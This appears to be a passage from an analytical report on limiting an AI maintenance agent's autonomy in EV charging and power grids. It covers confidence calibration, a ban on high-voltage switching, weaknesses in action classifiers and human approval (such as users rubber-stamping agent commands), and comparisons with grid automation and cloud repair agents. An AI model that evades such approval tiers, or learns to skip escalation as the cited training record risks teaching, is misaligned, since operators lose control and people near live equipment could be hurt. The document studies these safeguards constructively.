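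Auralink's score has an advantage because Cherifi fitted it to outcomes instead of asking the model how sure it was. How well that fit holds in unfamiliar conditions is less certain. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that monitors a coding agent and predicts early on whether it will succeed. On agents missing from its training data, the program had persistent errors of about 14 percentage points when predicting success for GPT-5-mini and 11 when predicting failure for Claude Opus 4.6, though it was not badly calibrated in general. An average over all the agents would have hidden both errors.

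Calibration methods for question answering have similar limits. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its statistical guarantee does not hold when new questions differ in kind from those used for calibration. On questions in other languages, its method still had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) also reduced but did not eliminate miscalibration on unfamiliar questions.

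In a charging network, a new charger model or firmware version could cause such a shift. Auralink's novelty sign should then lower the score if the case looks unfamiliar. But a broken sensor that keeps reporting a normal temperature looks familiar, so it would not trigger this drop. Operators also cannot rely on model developers to measure calibration for them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the model releases it examined reported dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results.

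### Where confidence gating works

For frequent repairs with limited consequences, a calibrated score is still very useful. When Cherifi removed the calibration step, diagnostic accuracy barely changed, from 87.6% to 87.1%, but the share of incidents resolved autonomously fell from 78% to 42.8%. On the example network, people would have to handle 176 more cases a day. The model's raw probabilities were mostly too low to pass the threshold, even though the test used 0.85 instead of 0.90. The uncorrected scores made the system too cautious here, whereas AI agents are usually not cautious enough.

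Part of this gain may come from setting the threshold correctly. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a lower threshold on the unscaled scores would select the same actions. Finding the right threshold requires outcome data with or without scaling. Cherifi does not report how many wrong actions the uncalibrated version took, so it is unclear how many the extra autonomy added.

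The required score depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a successful repair brings a benefit B and a failed one causes a loss L, acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability of success. At p = 0.95, this holds if the loss is less than 19 times the benefit. A protocol reset is well within that limit, because a failed one does little harm compared with the benefit of saving a technician's visit. Operators would also soon detect a badly calibrated score from hundreds of new outcomes a day. If the loss would be 100,000 times the benefit, p would have to exceed 0.99999, and an operator cannot determine from 2,000 labelled cases whether it does.

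## Why exclude high-voltage switching whatever the confidence?

Cherifi bars Auralink from high-voltage switching because a mistake could injure someone or damage property, but leaves it to safety regulators and engineering bodies to describe how. In the worst cases, the harm is done before anyone can react.

### What one wrong operation can do

The most direct danger is to someone working on a line that is supposed to be dead. If a switch connects that line to a power source, current can flow through anyone touching it. This can happen without a command. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, an online guide from the US workplace safety regulator, warns that stray radio waves have operated remotely controlled switches.

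An arc flash can injure people who aren't touching any equipment. Crews connect a dead line to earth for safety, and if the line is energised before they remove that connection, it short-circuits. The current may then jump through the air as an arc that melts metal and burns anyone nearby. OSHA's regulation for power companies requires arc-rated protection over most of the body where the estimated heat exceeds 2 calories per square centimetre.

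Opening a switch can also cause an arc. A circuit breaker can put out the arc that forms when its contacts separate, but a disconnector generally cannot, because it is meant to isolate equipment that no longer carries current. Opening a disconnector under load can draw a long arc beside the person operating it, so OSHA requires that devices employees use to open circuits under load be designed to interrupt the current involved.

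Closing a breaker between two live sources can wreck machinery. Grid voltage alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and a generator has to be in step with it before the two are connected. IEEE PSRC's *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a report by protection engineers, works through a case in which the generator and grid voltages are exactly opposed. The voltage across the breaker is then twice the normal value, and the current reaches six times the generator's rating. The generator's windings are braced for a short circuit at its terminals, which produces only five times the rating. The report also mentions a transformer that developed a fault after such a closing and was wrecked by a second.

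Reclosing a line near a generator carries a similar risk. NERC (2016), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, warns that the jolt can damage the generator's shaft at once or wear it out over time. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes a 2007 experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory in which repeatedly closing a breaker out of step damaged a generator.

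A fast charger has smaller versions of most of these hazards.

| On the grid | In a fast charger |
|---|---|
| Energising a line while a crew works on it | Closing the contactors while a technician has the cabinet open, or while the cable is damaged |
| Connecting sources that are out of step | Closing the contactors when the charger and battery voltages differ, which causes a surge that can weld the contacts together |
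| Opening a disconnector under load | Opening the contactors at full charging current, which draws an arc |

Direct current makes arcing worse than the voltage suggests. Alternating current falls to zero many times a second, which helps an arc go out, but direct current does not. An arc can weld a contactor's contacts together, and the contactor can then no longer disconnect the battery.

Cherifi's other example of a critical action, overriding thermal protection, is dangerous in a different way. Thermal protection normally cuts the charger's current when a connector gets too hot. Overriding it may do no harm for several minutes, so an automatic check might still reverse the action in time. But the override also removes protection against the next mistake, and if the agent has wrongly classified the temperature sensor as faulty, its own check will probably ignore that sensor too.

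### Why the other safeguards are not enough

A rate limit still permits the first action, and rollback cannot undo an injury.

Fixed rules have the advantage of running before the action, but they can only test what the software knows, and it may not know that someone is touching the equipment. An accident at the SLAC laboratory in California in December 2022 shows how misleading the available signs can be. According to the Department of Energy's *Electrocution Hazard* (2025), an electrician with more than 20 years' experience opened a breaker, saw the building lights go out and concluded that the switchgear was dead. A second source was still feeding it at 12,470 volts. The electrician then disconnected a battery, which turned off every meter and indicator light on the front of the switchgear. After a break, the electrician reached inside and touched a live part, and a colleague had to pull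 them free.

Software that relied on those meters would also have missed the voltage, and no meter records where a person's hands are. Auralink's reconnection script will not start while a charger is in its maintenance state, but this protects technicians only if they have remembered to put the charger in that state.

A high confidence score cannot fill this gap, since even 2,000 cases without an accident leave a rate of 1 in 670 plausible.

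The argument is stronger for closing a circuit than for opening one, because opening a breaker usually makes the line safer for anyone touching it. Opening one can still black out a hospital or overload a neighbouring line, but operators can often reverse those effects. Cherifi's ban applies equally to opening and closing.

### When 99.9% is enough

Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident in each of two proposed actions, and that its confidence is exactly right. The amounts are invented, and the saving is the staff time that automation avoids.

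| | Protocol reset | Closing a high-voltage breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Saving if the action is right | $200 | $200 |
| Average loss if it is wrong | $400 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected saving at 99.9% | $199.80 | $199.80 |
| Expected loss at 99.9% | $0.40 | $1,000 |
| Confidence needed to break even | 66.7% | 99.98% |

The reset is clearly worthwhile, unlike the breaker operation, which would be worthwhile only if the agent were wrong less than about once in 5,000 operations. Showing that the agent is this reliable would take about 15,000 operations without a mistake.

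The result depends heavily on how often a wrong closing does serious damage. The $1 million average assumes that one in ten causes $10 million of harm and the rest cause none. If only one in 100 did, the expected loss would be $100 and automation would be worthwhile. An operator who thought the two assumptions equally likely should still reject automation, because the expected loss would average $550. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it falls far short of proving that no level of confidence could be enough.

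### A ban compared with a penalty

Auralink uses both: safety-critical parts lower an action's confidence score, and a separate list bars some actions at any score.

The penalty for safety-critical parts would not reliably prevent automated switching on its own. In Cherifi's formula, if the other signs add up to 5, the score without the penalty is 0.993. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 0.953, which is still above the 0.90 needed to act.

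A bigger problem is that the formula bases the penalty on how often actions fail and not on how much harm they do. If contactor operations succeeded about as often as other actions in the cases used for fitting, their penalty would be close to zero. An engineer could set a huge penalty by hand, but that would amount to a ban, and one harder to check than an explicit rule.

A rule that rejects every contactor command also stays the same through the weekly retraining, while each new version of the model could score the same action differently. But the rule blocks all the correct switching operations along with the wrong ones. For an action with limited harm, such as lowering a charger's power, that loss is too great, and a penalty makes more sense because the system can still act when the evidence is good.

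### Which actions count as switching?

The ban works only if the software recognises a forbidden action when the model proposes one, and Cherifi's two lists are inconsistent. The first bars the agent from changing firmware that affects safety functions, while the second puts firmware updates in general in the elevated tier, which allows them with confirmation. Emergency stops appear only on the first list, and thermal protection only on the second.

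These differences matter because the printed safety check automatically rejects only critical actions. The sample training record for the "elevated" firmware patch is marked as needing no escalation and has a confidence of 0.89, which is high enough to act under Cherifi's score bands but not under the main loop's stricter threshold. A model trained on many such records could learn that patches need no approval.

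It is also unclear what assigns the labels. A fixed table of commands would classify the same command the same way every time, but if a language model assigns them, the ban depends on the judgement it was supposed to override. If a large network's agents proposed ten critical actions a day and the classifier mislabelled 1% of them, about 36 a year would get past the ban.

A correct label can still omit a side effect. Restarting a fast charger during a session cuts the current and opens the contactors, although neither effect appears in the command's name. Ending a session has the same effects, and Cherifi allows it with confirmation.

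Classifying commands by everything they can physically cause would close this gap, but it would also exclude charging itself, which requires closing the contactors. A more workable rule would let the agent request a restart or the end of a session, while the charger's fixed controller lowers the current, checks its interlocks and controls when the contactors move. The agent's computer would have no connection for operating the contactors directly, so the protection would not depend on how commands are labelled. Cherifi does not distinguish between requesting a switching operation and carrying it out.

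The grid has a partial equivalent in the synchrocheck relay, which compares the voltages on both sides of a breaker and can block it from closing when they are too far out of step. It would stop an agent from connecting a generator at the wrong moment, but it cannot detect a person on the line.

### What a person adds

Leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person does something the software cannot. OSHA sets out the procedure for making a power line safe to work on:

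1. The worker in charge of the crew asks the system operator, who controls the network from a central office, to disconnect the line.
2. A qualified person identifies every source that could feed it, and the steps for disconnecting them go into a switching order.
3. Staff open the switches, lock or disable them, and attach tags.
4. The operator disables automatic devices such as reclosers, and sets remotely controlled switches to local control.
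5. The crew tests the line with a voltage detector.
6. The crew connects it to earth.

Until all this is done, the crew has to treat the line as live. Before anyone restores power, the worker in charge must warn the crew, make sure everyone is clear and have the earth connections removed. Under OSHA's regulation, nobody else may release the line unless that responsibility has been formally transferred.

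EPRI's *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005) adds further checks. A second person reviews each switching order. When the operator gives an instruction, the field worker repeats it, and the operator confirms that it was repeated correctly. Staff may stop the job whenever they doubt that the switching is right. In the 115,000-volt procedure of Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington State, the field employee also checks that the switch is still open before removing the warning cards.

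Much of this has little to do with human judgement. An AI could draft a switching order, and might be good at spotting a forgotten second source. But from a control room it can't put a voltage detector on the conductor or check who is standing next to it.

The procedure also weakens the most obvious argument for the ban. If the crew has followed the procedure, remote control of the line's switches is already disabled, so a wrong command from an AI agent should have no effect. The ban matters more when no formal procedure is in force, for example when a passer-by touches a fallen wire, a driver picks up a damaged charging cable, or a technician skips a step.

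### How often people get it wrong

*Switching Practices Survey* (Beare, 2000) collected answers from 159 operating units at 133 North American utilities. 120 units gave enough information to calculate errors per switching request. Beare set aside units with fewer than 365 requests a year, where a single error could distort the rate, and compared the 28 best remaining units with the 28 worst.

| Group | Errors per 1,000 requests | Errors a year at 3,500 requests |
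|---|---|---|
| Best 28 units | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3.5 |
| Worst 28 units | 2.4 to 48 | 8 to 168 |

The figure of 3,500 requests is close to the survey's average. The rates are rough because each utility used its own definition of an error. Most counted any breach of procedure, even a harmless one. A request can also involve many separate operations, so the rate per operation is lower. The utilities chose whether to answer, and the data are more than 25 years old. The utilities may also have undercounted errors, since EPRI warns that mistakes can go undiscovered even where the error rate is low.

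According to EPRI, the most common switching error is operating the wrong component. A contributor to the *Health and Safety Forum* (2024) of New Zealand's Electricity Engineers' Association (EEA) reported much the same from recent experience. Software could help prevent this error, without being allowed to operate switches itself, by checking that the device in front of the worker matches the one in the order.

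### If people make mistakes too, why ban the machine?

A ban on automated high-voltage switching leaves the work to people, who can make mistakes. At SLAC, the electrician had departed from the switching order, tested a 120-volt wall socket instead of the switchgear, and not responded when a colleague pointed out that a label listed two power sources. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes a crew at a Canadian utility that saw signs of a bad closing, attributed them to a small timing error, and carried on testing without considering that the generator might have been completely out of phase.

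But a switching error doesn't always cause an accident, because the voltage test or the earth connection can still save a worker who opens the wrong switch. The Department of Energy concludes that one more test before anyone touched the equipment would have revealed the second source at SLAC. The human error rates come from a system with these barriers, so a fair comparison would give an AI agent the same ones.

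Nobody appears to have published an AI agent's error rate on real switching requests. Auralink's false-positive rate of 3.8% comes from charger repairs, so it means little that this is 38 times the upper limit for Beare's best group. This objection would succeed if an agent made fewer errors than good human operators with the same locks and tests in place. For now, the ban is justified more by our not knowing the agent's error rate than by the reliability of human operators.

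### Does approval become routine?

A person who approves hundreds of safe requests may stop reading them. The best recent evidence comes from software, where Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands. In an experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

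Adding a human to the classifier raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just six dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not risking their own projects. But neither caveat seems enough to explain a drop to 5%.

This is a serious problem for Auralink's elevated tier, where a person confirms what the agent proposes. It is less serious for switching if people plan the job themselves. The same users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent shows them before it starts work, which suggests people look harder at a whole plan than at a stream of single commands. A switching order is much more like a plan. The problem would return if an AI wrote every order and the operator just signed it.

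The results also don't support leaving switching to a classifier, since 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic keeps a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Should the ban be permanent?

The rule holds "regardless of confidence", even though models are improving quickly. A better model would diagnose faults more accurately and choose the wrong breaker less often, but it still couldn't detect a technician touching the conductor without data from the site. Electronic locks that report who is working on a line, or voltage detectors that the agent could read, might do more to justify lifting the ban than a more capable model would.

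It is sensible to keep the ban but state what would end it. An agent could propose switching orders for years without carrying any out, while engineers compared them with the orders that people wrote. At 3,500 requests a year, one utility would need more than four years to collect the 15,000 clean cases in the earlier example. Twenty utilities together could collect them in under three months, with fewer changes to the model during that time. But agreement with human orders would not prove that an order was safe, since people sometimes miss a second source too.

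Operators could then lift the ban one operation at a time, perhaps starting with opening a breaker that people can easily close again. Cherifi sets no such conditions. Waiting to lift the ban also carries a risk, because people switch equipment slowly. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the voltage rose faster than operators could connect equipment by hand.

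## Is high-voltage switching really never automated?

Power systems automate some high-voltage switching, so the rule that only a person may order it does not hold literally. Protection relays open high-voltage breakers without human approval because a short circuit can wreck a transformer before an operator has read the alarm. Other automatic schemes disconnect power stations, cut off whole districts or reroute supply around a damaged line. Fast chargers also connect and disconnect several hundred volts in every charging session without a technician. The rule is defensible only as a limit on which kinds of system may order switching, and in what situations.

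### Automatic switching on the grid

Grid companies use several kinds of automatic switching. The times here are typical and vary with the equipment.

| Scheme | What starts it | What it switches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | A fault or abnormal voltage | The nearest breakers | About 0.1 seconds |
| Remedial action scheme | The loss of a particular line or power station | Generators, customers or other lines | Under a second |
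| Load shedding | Falling grid frequency | Blocks of customers | Under a second |
| Automatic voltage control | Voltage outside a set band | Reactors and capacitors | Seconds to minutes |
| Fault isolation and restoration | A fault on a local line | Switches along the line | Up to a few minutes |
| Programmed sequence | An operator's command | Breakers and disconnectors, in order | Minutes |

A remedial action scheme protects a region, unlike a protection relay, which monitors one piece of equipment. NERC defines it as a scheme designed to "detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". One such scheme responds to the loss of the direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles, which can carry about 3,000 MW. If the line fails while heavily loaded, its power shifts onto the alternating-current lines beside it and could overload them, so the scheme disconnects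 generators in the Northwest. Engineers calculate in advance how much generation to disconnect at each level of flow.

Load shedding deals with a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 Hz, relays start to disconnect blocks of customers at 49 Hz and disconnect more if the frequency keeps falling. Operators accept that this protection can leave many customers without power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), reports that a frequency event in Britain in August 2019 left more than a million customers without power for nearly an hour.

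On local networks, the automatic scheme can also restore power. If a tree falls on the middle third of a line, for example, the substation breaker trips and everyone on the line loses power. Software then uses readings from switches along the line to find the damaged section and opens the switches on both sides of it. It closes the substation breaker to restore the first third. If a neighbouring line has spare capacity, the software connects the last third to it, so only customers in the middle have to wait for a crew.

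The US Department of Energy reviewed early projects of this kind in 2014. At best, the schemes reduced the number of customers interrupted by a single outage by 45% and the total minutes of interruption by 51%. The review also found that fully automatic switching usually saved more minutes than schemes in which an operator started each step, so requiring human approval here would measurably increase interruption time.

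Automatic voltage control is common in some countries and rare in others. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), France automates about half of its static voltage control equipment, which consists of reactors that lower voltage and capacitors that raise it. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault made 35 such devices switch automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but EPRI credits the automatic switching with helping to prevent a collapse.

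Programmed sequences are closest to the planned switching that Cherifi's ban seems meant to cover. Chinese grid companies use them widely in substations. An operator selects a circuit's final state, such as disconnected for maintenance. The software retrieves a stored sequence, simulates it, checks the interlocks and operates the devices one at a time. After each disconnector moves, two independent indications of its position must agree before the sequence continues. This largely prevents the most common human switching error, operating the wrong component. A person still decides to switch the circuit, but no longer orders each operation.

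### How a fast charger closes its contactors

Under the vehicle industry's definition of high voltage, every fast-charging session includes automated high-voltage switching. IEC 61851-23, the international standard for DC charging stations, covers the Combined Charging System, the usual fast-charging connection in Europe. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The car and charger exchange their voltage and current limits, and the connector locks.
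2. With the car's contactors still open, the charger applies a test voltage to the cable and measures the insulation. If too much current could leak to earth, the session ends.
3. The charger adjusts its output to match the battery's voltage.
4. Once the two voltages differ by less than 20 volts, the car closes its contactors.
5. The charging current rises, and the charger keeps monitoring the insulation.
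6. At the end, the charger reduces the current almost to zero before the contactors open. The connector unlocks only after its voltage has fallen below 60 volts.

Many chargers also have contactors of their own on the output side, which the charger's controller operates as part of the same sequence.

The checks cover a contactor's main hazards: a damaged cable, mismatched voltages and opening under load. If each station in Cherifi's 10,000-station network served ten cars a day, the network's contactors would close at least 100,000 times a day. The driver starts each session but knows nothing about the insulation or the voltage difference, so safety depends entirely on the fixed checks.

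Cherifi's ban can therefore apply only to the AI agent, not to the charger's own controller.

### Designed logic and learned judgement

Each of these schemes responds to a condition that engineers defined beforehand. The logic uses a few measurements, selects from a short list of responses, and gives the same response to the same readings until somebody changes it. Engineers can therefore test it against that condition before connecting it to a breaker.

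An agent like Auralink has a more open-ended task. It has to work out what is wrong from a charger's history, its readings and a set of manuals, and decide whether anything needs doing. The possible cases are practically unlimited, and weekly retraining can change the agent's response to any of them. A more accurate version of the rule would bar a learned model from ordering high-voltage switching on its own judgement, but allow switching by logic that engineers have designed and tested for a defined condition.

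The advantage of fixed logic over a model is that people can find its mistakes by reading it, not that it makes better decisions. If a relay should disconnect a generator at 440 kilovolts but is set to 430, anyone who compares the setting with the requirement can see the error. Nobody can find a comparable error in a model with 14 billion parameters by inspecting the numbers.

The distinction has a drawback, though, because fixed logic handles only the situations its designers foresaw, and a good model might recognise danger in one they missed. A person can handle such situations if there is time, but on a power grid there may be only minutes or less.

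### Cases near the line

The hardest case is a model that only chooses when to start a fixed switching sequence. Engineers can test such a design by asking whether they would accept the sequence if it started at random moments. If they would, the model's timing cannot add much danger, provided that a rate limit stops it from starting the sequence repeatedly.

A charging session comes close to passing. If an agent started one with a damaged cable, the insulation test should catch the damage. If a technician had the cabinet open, the sequence would be safe only if opening the door triggered an interlock. A session therefore passes only if its sequence has a check for every serious hazard, and engineers can go through those hazards one by one.

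A sequence that restores power to a transmission line fails the test, because every step could run correctly while a crew was still working on the line. The danger then lies in the decision to start, so a model that makes this decision is in effect doing high-voltage switching, even if it never commands a breaker directly.

Suppose engineers train a small neural network inside a relay to recognise faults from current and voltage, then fix its parameters and test it on millions of simulated faults. Although it is a learned model, it has a defined task, few inputs and fixed behaviour. It may deserve more trust than a hand-written program that tries to handle every situation, although the simulations may have left out some kinds of fault. The half-billion-parameter model in Auralink's charger firmware might deserve trust on the same grounds, but Cherifi reports no such test of it.

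Some restoration software calculates a plan for the network's current state, so it may carry out a combination of operations that no engineer has seen before. But each plan has explicit limits, and the software runs only after a fault has cut the power. An LLM whose plans pass the same checks would be fairly similar, except that it might also decide for itself whether there is a fault.

Changing a relay's settings doesn't switch anything immediately, but it determines which breakers will open later. An agent barred from opening a breaker should also be barred from lowering the threshold at which a relay opens it. Cherifi's ban covers this case because grid protection relays are on the list of equipment the agent may not touch.

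### How the Iberian grid collapsed

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, shows the dangers of both manual and automatic switching. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because overvoltage caused it.

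In an alternating-current grid, some power moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call it reactive power and measure it in Mvar. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and a surplus pushes the voltage up. To bring the voltage down, operators can have generators absorb reactive power or connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb it.

Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. For an output of P megawatts and a power factor f, the amount absorbed is

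Q = P × tan(arccos f)

At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs about 100 Mvar of reactive power. If the plant stops producing, it also stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises. The higher voltage can then make another plant disconnect.

Before the collapse, there were two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, including 11 in Spain according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations.

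POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E give the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
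| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last connection, trips |

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because they switched reactors manually and each decision took time. They had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large trip, and another 24 seconds before the alternating-current links to France opened.

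Meanwhile, the automatic devices acted fast enough to make things worse. Each generator that tripped on high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and points out that operators plan the grid to survive any single failure, not nine. The trade publication Digital Substation counts ten or more trips that broke the requirements. Some relays had thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly when they should have waited for a brief surge to pass.

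### Would automatic reactors have prevented it?

Published accounts of the expert panel's recommendation on automatic switching differ on how strong it is. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that approaches to such situations "should be analysed in detail", with a common European approach to be considered "where appropriate". POWER Magazine's much firmer summary is that grid operators should implement automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's wording is probably closer to the original, since it keeps qualifications that summaries tend to drop. ENTSO-E's list of headline recommendations includes dynamic voltage control but not automatic reactors. The recommendation is voluntary in either form.

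There is a decent case that faster switching would have helped. About 42% of the reactor capacity was unused, and the panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI also calls automatic switching an efficient defence for grids with many reactors and capacitors, and notes that Spain makes little use of it. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish electricity companies, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in findings that blame the grid operator, but the Swedish case and the French practice are evidence from other sources.

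Automatic reactors alone might not have prevented the blackout. Much would have depended on the voltage at which they switched on. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, whereas the usual European limit is 420 kV. Red Eléctrica says the transmission voltage was still within the permitted range when the incorrect disconnections occurred. If so, a scheme set to act only above 435 kV would have acted too late to prevent them. One set at 420 kV might have acted earlier, but it would also have had to connect enough reactors in the right places within seconds.

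Switching reactors quickly is also risky. If 20 of them connected at once in response to the same high reading, they could pull the voltage too low, disconnect again and start an oscillation. Designers avoid this by giving each device a different threshold and delay, which makes the scheme slower.

A reactor is also a crude tool, since it is either connected or not. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that reactors cannot replace generators that continuously adjust the reactive power they absorb, as some conventional power stations were supposed to do that day. In its 2026 statement, the company cites simulations in which the blackout would not have happened if those stations had absorbed more. Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025) describes a study for the electricity companies' trade association that instead blames too little capacity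 for absorbing reactive power and poor management by Red Eléctrica. The two sides agree that the grid had too little effective voltage control, and disagree mainly about who should have provided it.

Electronic devices can do the same work much faster. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) contrasts manually switched reactors with STATCOMs, which use power electronics to absorb or supply reactive power, respond within hundreds of milliseconds, and need no breaker operation for each adjustment. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), from the Spanish energy regulator CNMC, recommends adapting the operation of Spain's planned reactors and rotating compensators to a more variable voltage, but only after a cost-benefit analysis.

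### When fixed logic meets the wrong situation

The blackout suggests that designed logic isn't safe just because engineers tested it. Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers corrects a low frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, and EPRI warns that this can make an overvoltage worse.

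The measures against oscillations had the same weakness. UKERC notes that operators' pre-defined actions dealt with the oscillations but aggravated the high voltage. A program following the same procedure would have had the same effect. Transformers that adjust their own voltage ratio can also fall behind. According to CNMC, rapid voltage changes force them to adjust continually and may temporarily leave them at the opposite of the ratio they need.

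An AI agent has a similar problem with cases unlike its training data, so the blackout weakens the claim that fixed logic is better at handling surprises. It supports the narrower claim that mistakes in fixed logic can be found. After the event, investigators could identify relay thresholds that were too low and delays that were missing, and engineers can now correct them one by one. They could have done so before the event, but only if someone had checked the settings.

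A mistake is also more dangerous when many devices make it at once. Each generator's relay protected its own equipment, and no single trip was large enough to black out a country, but many devices responded to the same voltage in the same way. AI agents that share a model can also make the same mistake together.

### How far learned switching has come

For several years, researchers have trained AI agents to switch simulated grids. The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE and its partners began in 2019. An agent has to keep a grid running for days or weeks of simulated time while demand changes and lines fail. It can disconnect lines or change how they join inside a substation, which redirects current without cutting anyone off. Switching is cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, and there are far too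 many possible layouts for a person to search.

The rules include a kind of rate limit. In the 2020 competitions, the simulation advanced in five-minute steps, and an agent that had changed a line or substation had to wait 15 minutes before changing the same one again. It could still act elsewhere on the grid at the next step, so it could intervene up to 288 times a day. The limit reflects real practice reasonably well. EPRI says that operators commonly wait between switching actions to see what each one does, because the effects on local networks are delayed.

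Human operators can also switch equipment faster than their security analysis updates. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage in Spain on the morning of the blackout. The programs that check a grid's security typically run every 5 to 15 minutes, so a burst of switching can leave operators relying on an outdated analysis. An AI agent that switched every few seconds would always have this problem unless it could run the analysis just as quickly.

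A team from the South Korean university KAIST won one of the 2020 competitions with an agent that acted only when a line was close to overload. Its learned component chose a target layout for the grid, and fixed rules decided the order of the changes. This design resembles the model that decides when to start a fixed sequence, and it has the same limitation because the ordering rules cannot correct a bad target. A 2021 competition also rewarded agents for warning a human operator before the agents lost control. Such warnings are a more useful way to express confidence than a score for each action.

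Success in these competitions is weak evidence that an agent could handle a collapse like the Iberian one. The simulator calculates a steady state for each five-minute step, but the cascade took less than 90 seconds from the first voltage rise to separation from the European grid. It would have begun and ended between two of the agent's decisions. The competitions test how well an agent relieves overloaded lines, a slower problem that leaves time for a person to review the plan.

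Agents based on LLMs are newer. Grid-Agent, presented in 2025, uses one LLM agent to plan switching, battery use and reductions in demand to correct overloads and out-of-range voltages. Another agent tries the plan in a simulated copy of the network and reverses it if it makes matters worse. The researchers tested Grid-Agent on standard model networks, where rollback is exact and nobody can be hurt.

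### What control rooms use in 2026

Control rooms already depend heavily on software, but most of it only advises operators. EPRI describes programs that simulate the failure of each important line or power station and list the failures that would push the grid past a limit. Operators then decide what to do. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has developed a tool called GridOptions that searches for substation layouts that would relieve overloads expected the next day, but people still make the choice.

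Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. But no grid operator appears to let a learned model decide autonomously when to open and close transmission breakers.

A good advisory tool could still have helped in Spain. The second oscillation ended at about 12:22, ten minutes before the voltage began its final rise. The tool could have tracked how many reactors were disconnected and how little margin the generators had before tripping, and suggested reconnecting some reactors while there was still time to do it by hand. This step would not have been obvious, because the voltage had settled below 420 kV and nothing looked urgent. EPRI found no public record of what the Spanish control room's tools predicted that morning, so it is unclear whether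 the operators lacked a warning or had one and could not act on it.

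## What has happened when autonomous systems ran with these limits, or without them?

Some cloud companies already let AI agents repair live network equipment without asking first. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a major cloud provider's system, in which LLM-based agents work on routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure Networking division.

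### Network repair at a large cloud provider

One agent classifies the incident, and a second writes a repair plan that includes the conditions for abandoning it. A third locks the device and carries out the plan, and a fourth checks the result.

Each action has to pass several checks before it runs. An agent may act only on the data centres or device types assigned to it, and the software sorts actions by risk, from read-only to destructive. One limit caps how often agents may act, and another caps how many devices they may affect at once. Neither Auralink nor Smith and Pai's networking draft has a fleet-wide limit like the second one.

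The software also predicts how far the harm from each action could spread, which Malik calls its blast radius. It works out which services and customers would suffer if the action went wrong, whether there is enough spare equipment to manage without the device, and whether other work in progress would add to the damage. If the predicted blast radius exceeds a threshold, the software refers the case to a person.

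After the repair, the checking agent monitors the device for a set period. If the repair fails its check or the network's health worsens, the system restores the saved configuration.

Agents gain authority gradually, from only suggesting repairs to making them unsupervised. If failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, the agents lose authority for that category. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to only suggesting repairs. This is a useful addition to a rate limit because it responds to results, not just the number of actions.

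Malik reports good results but leaves out most of the numbers needed to judge them.

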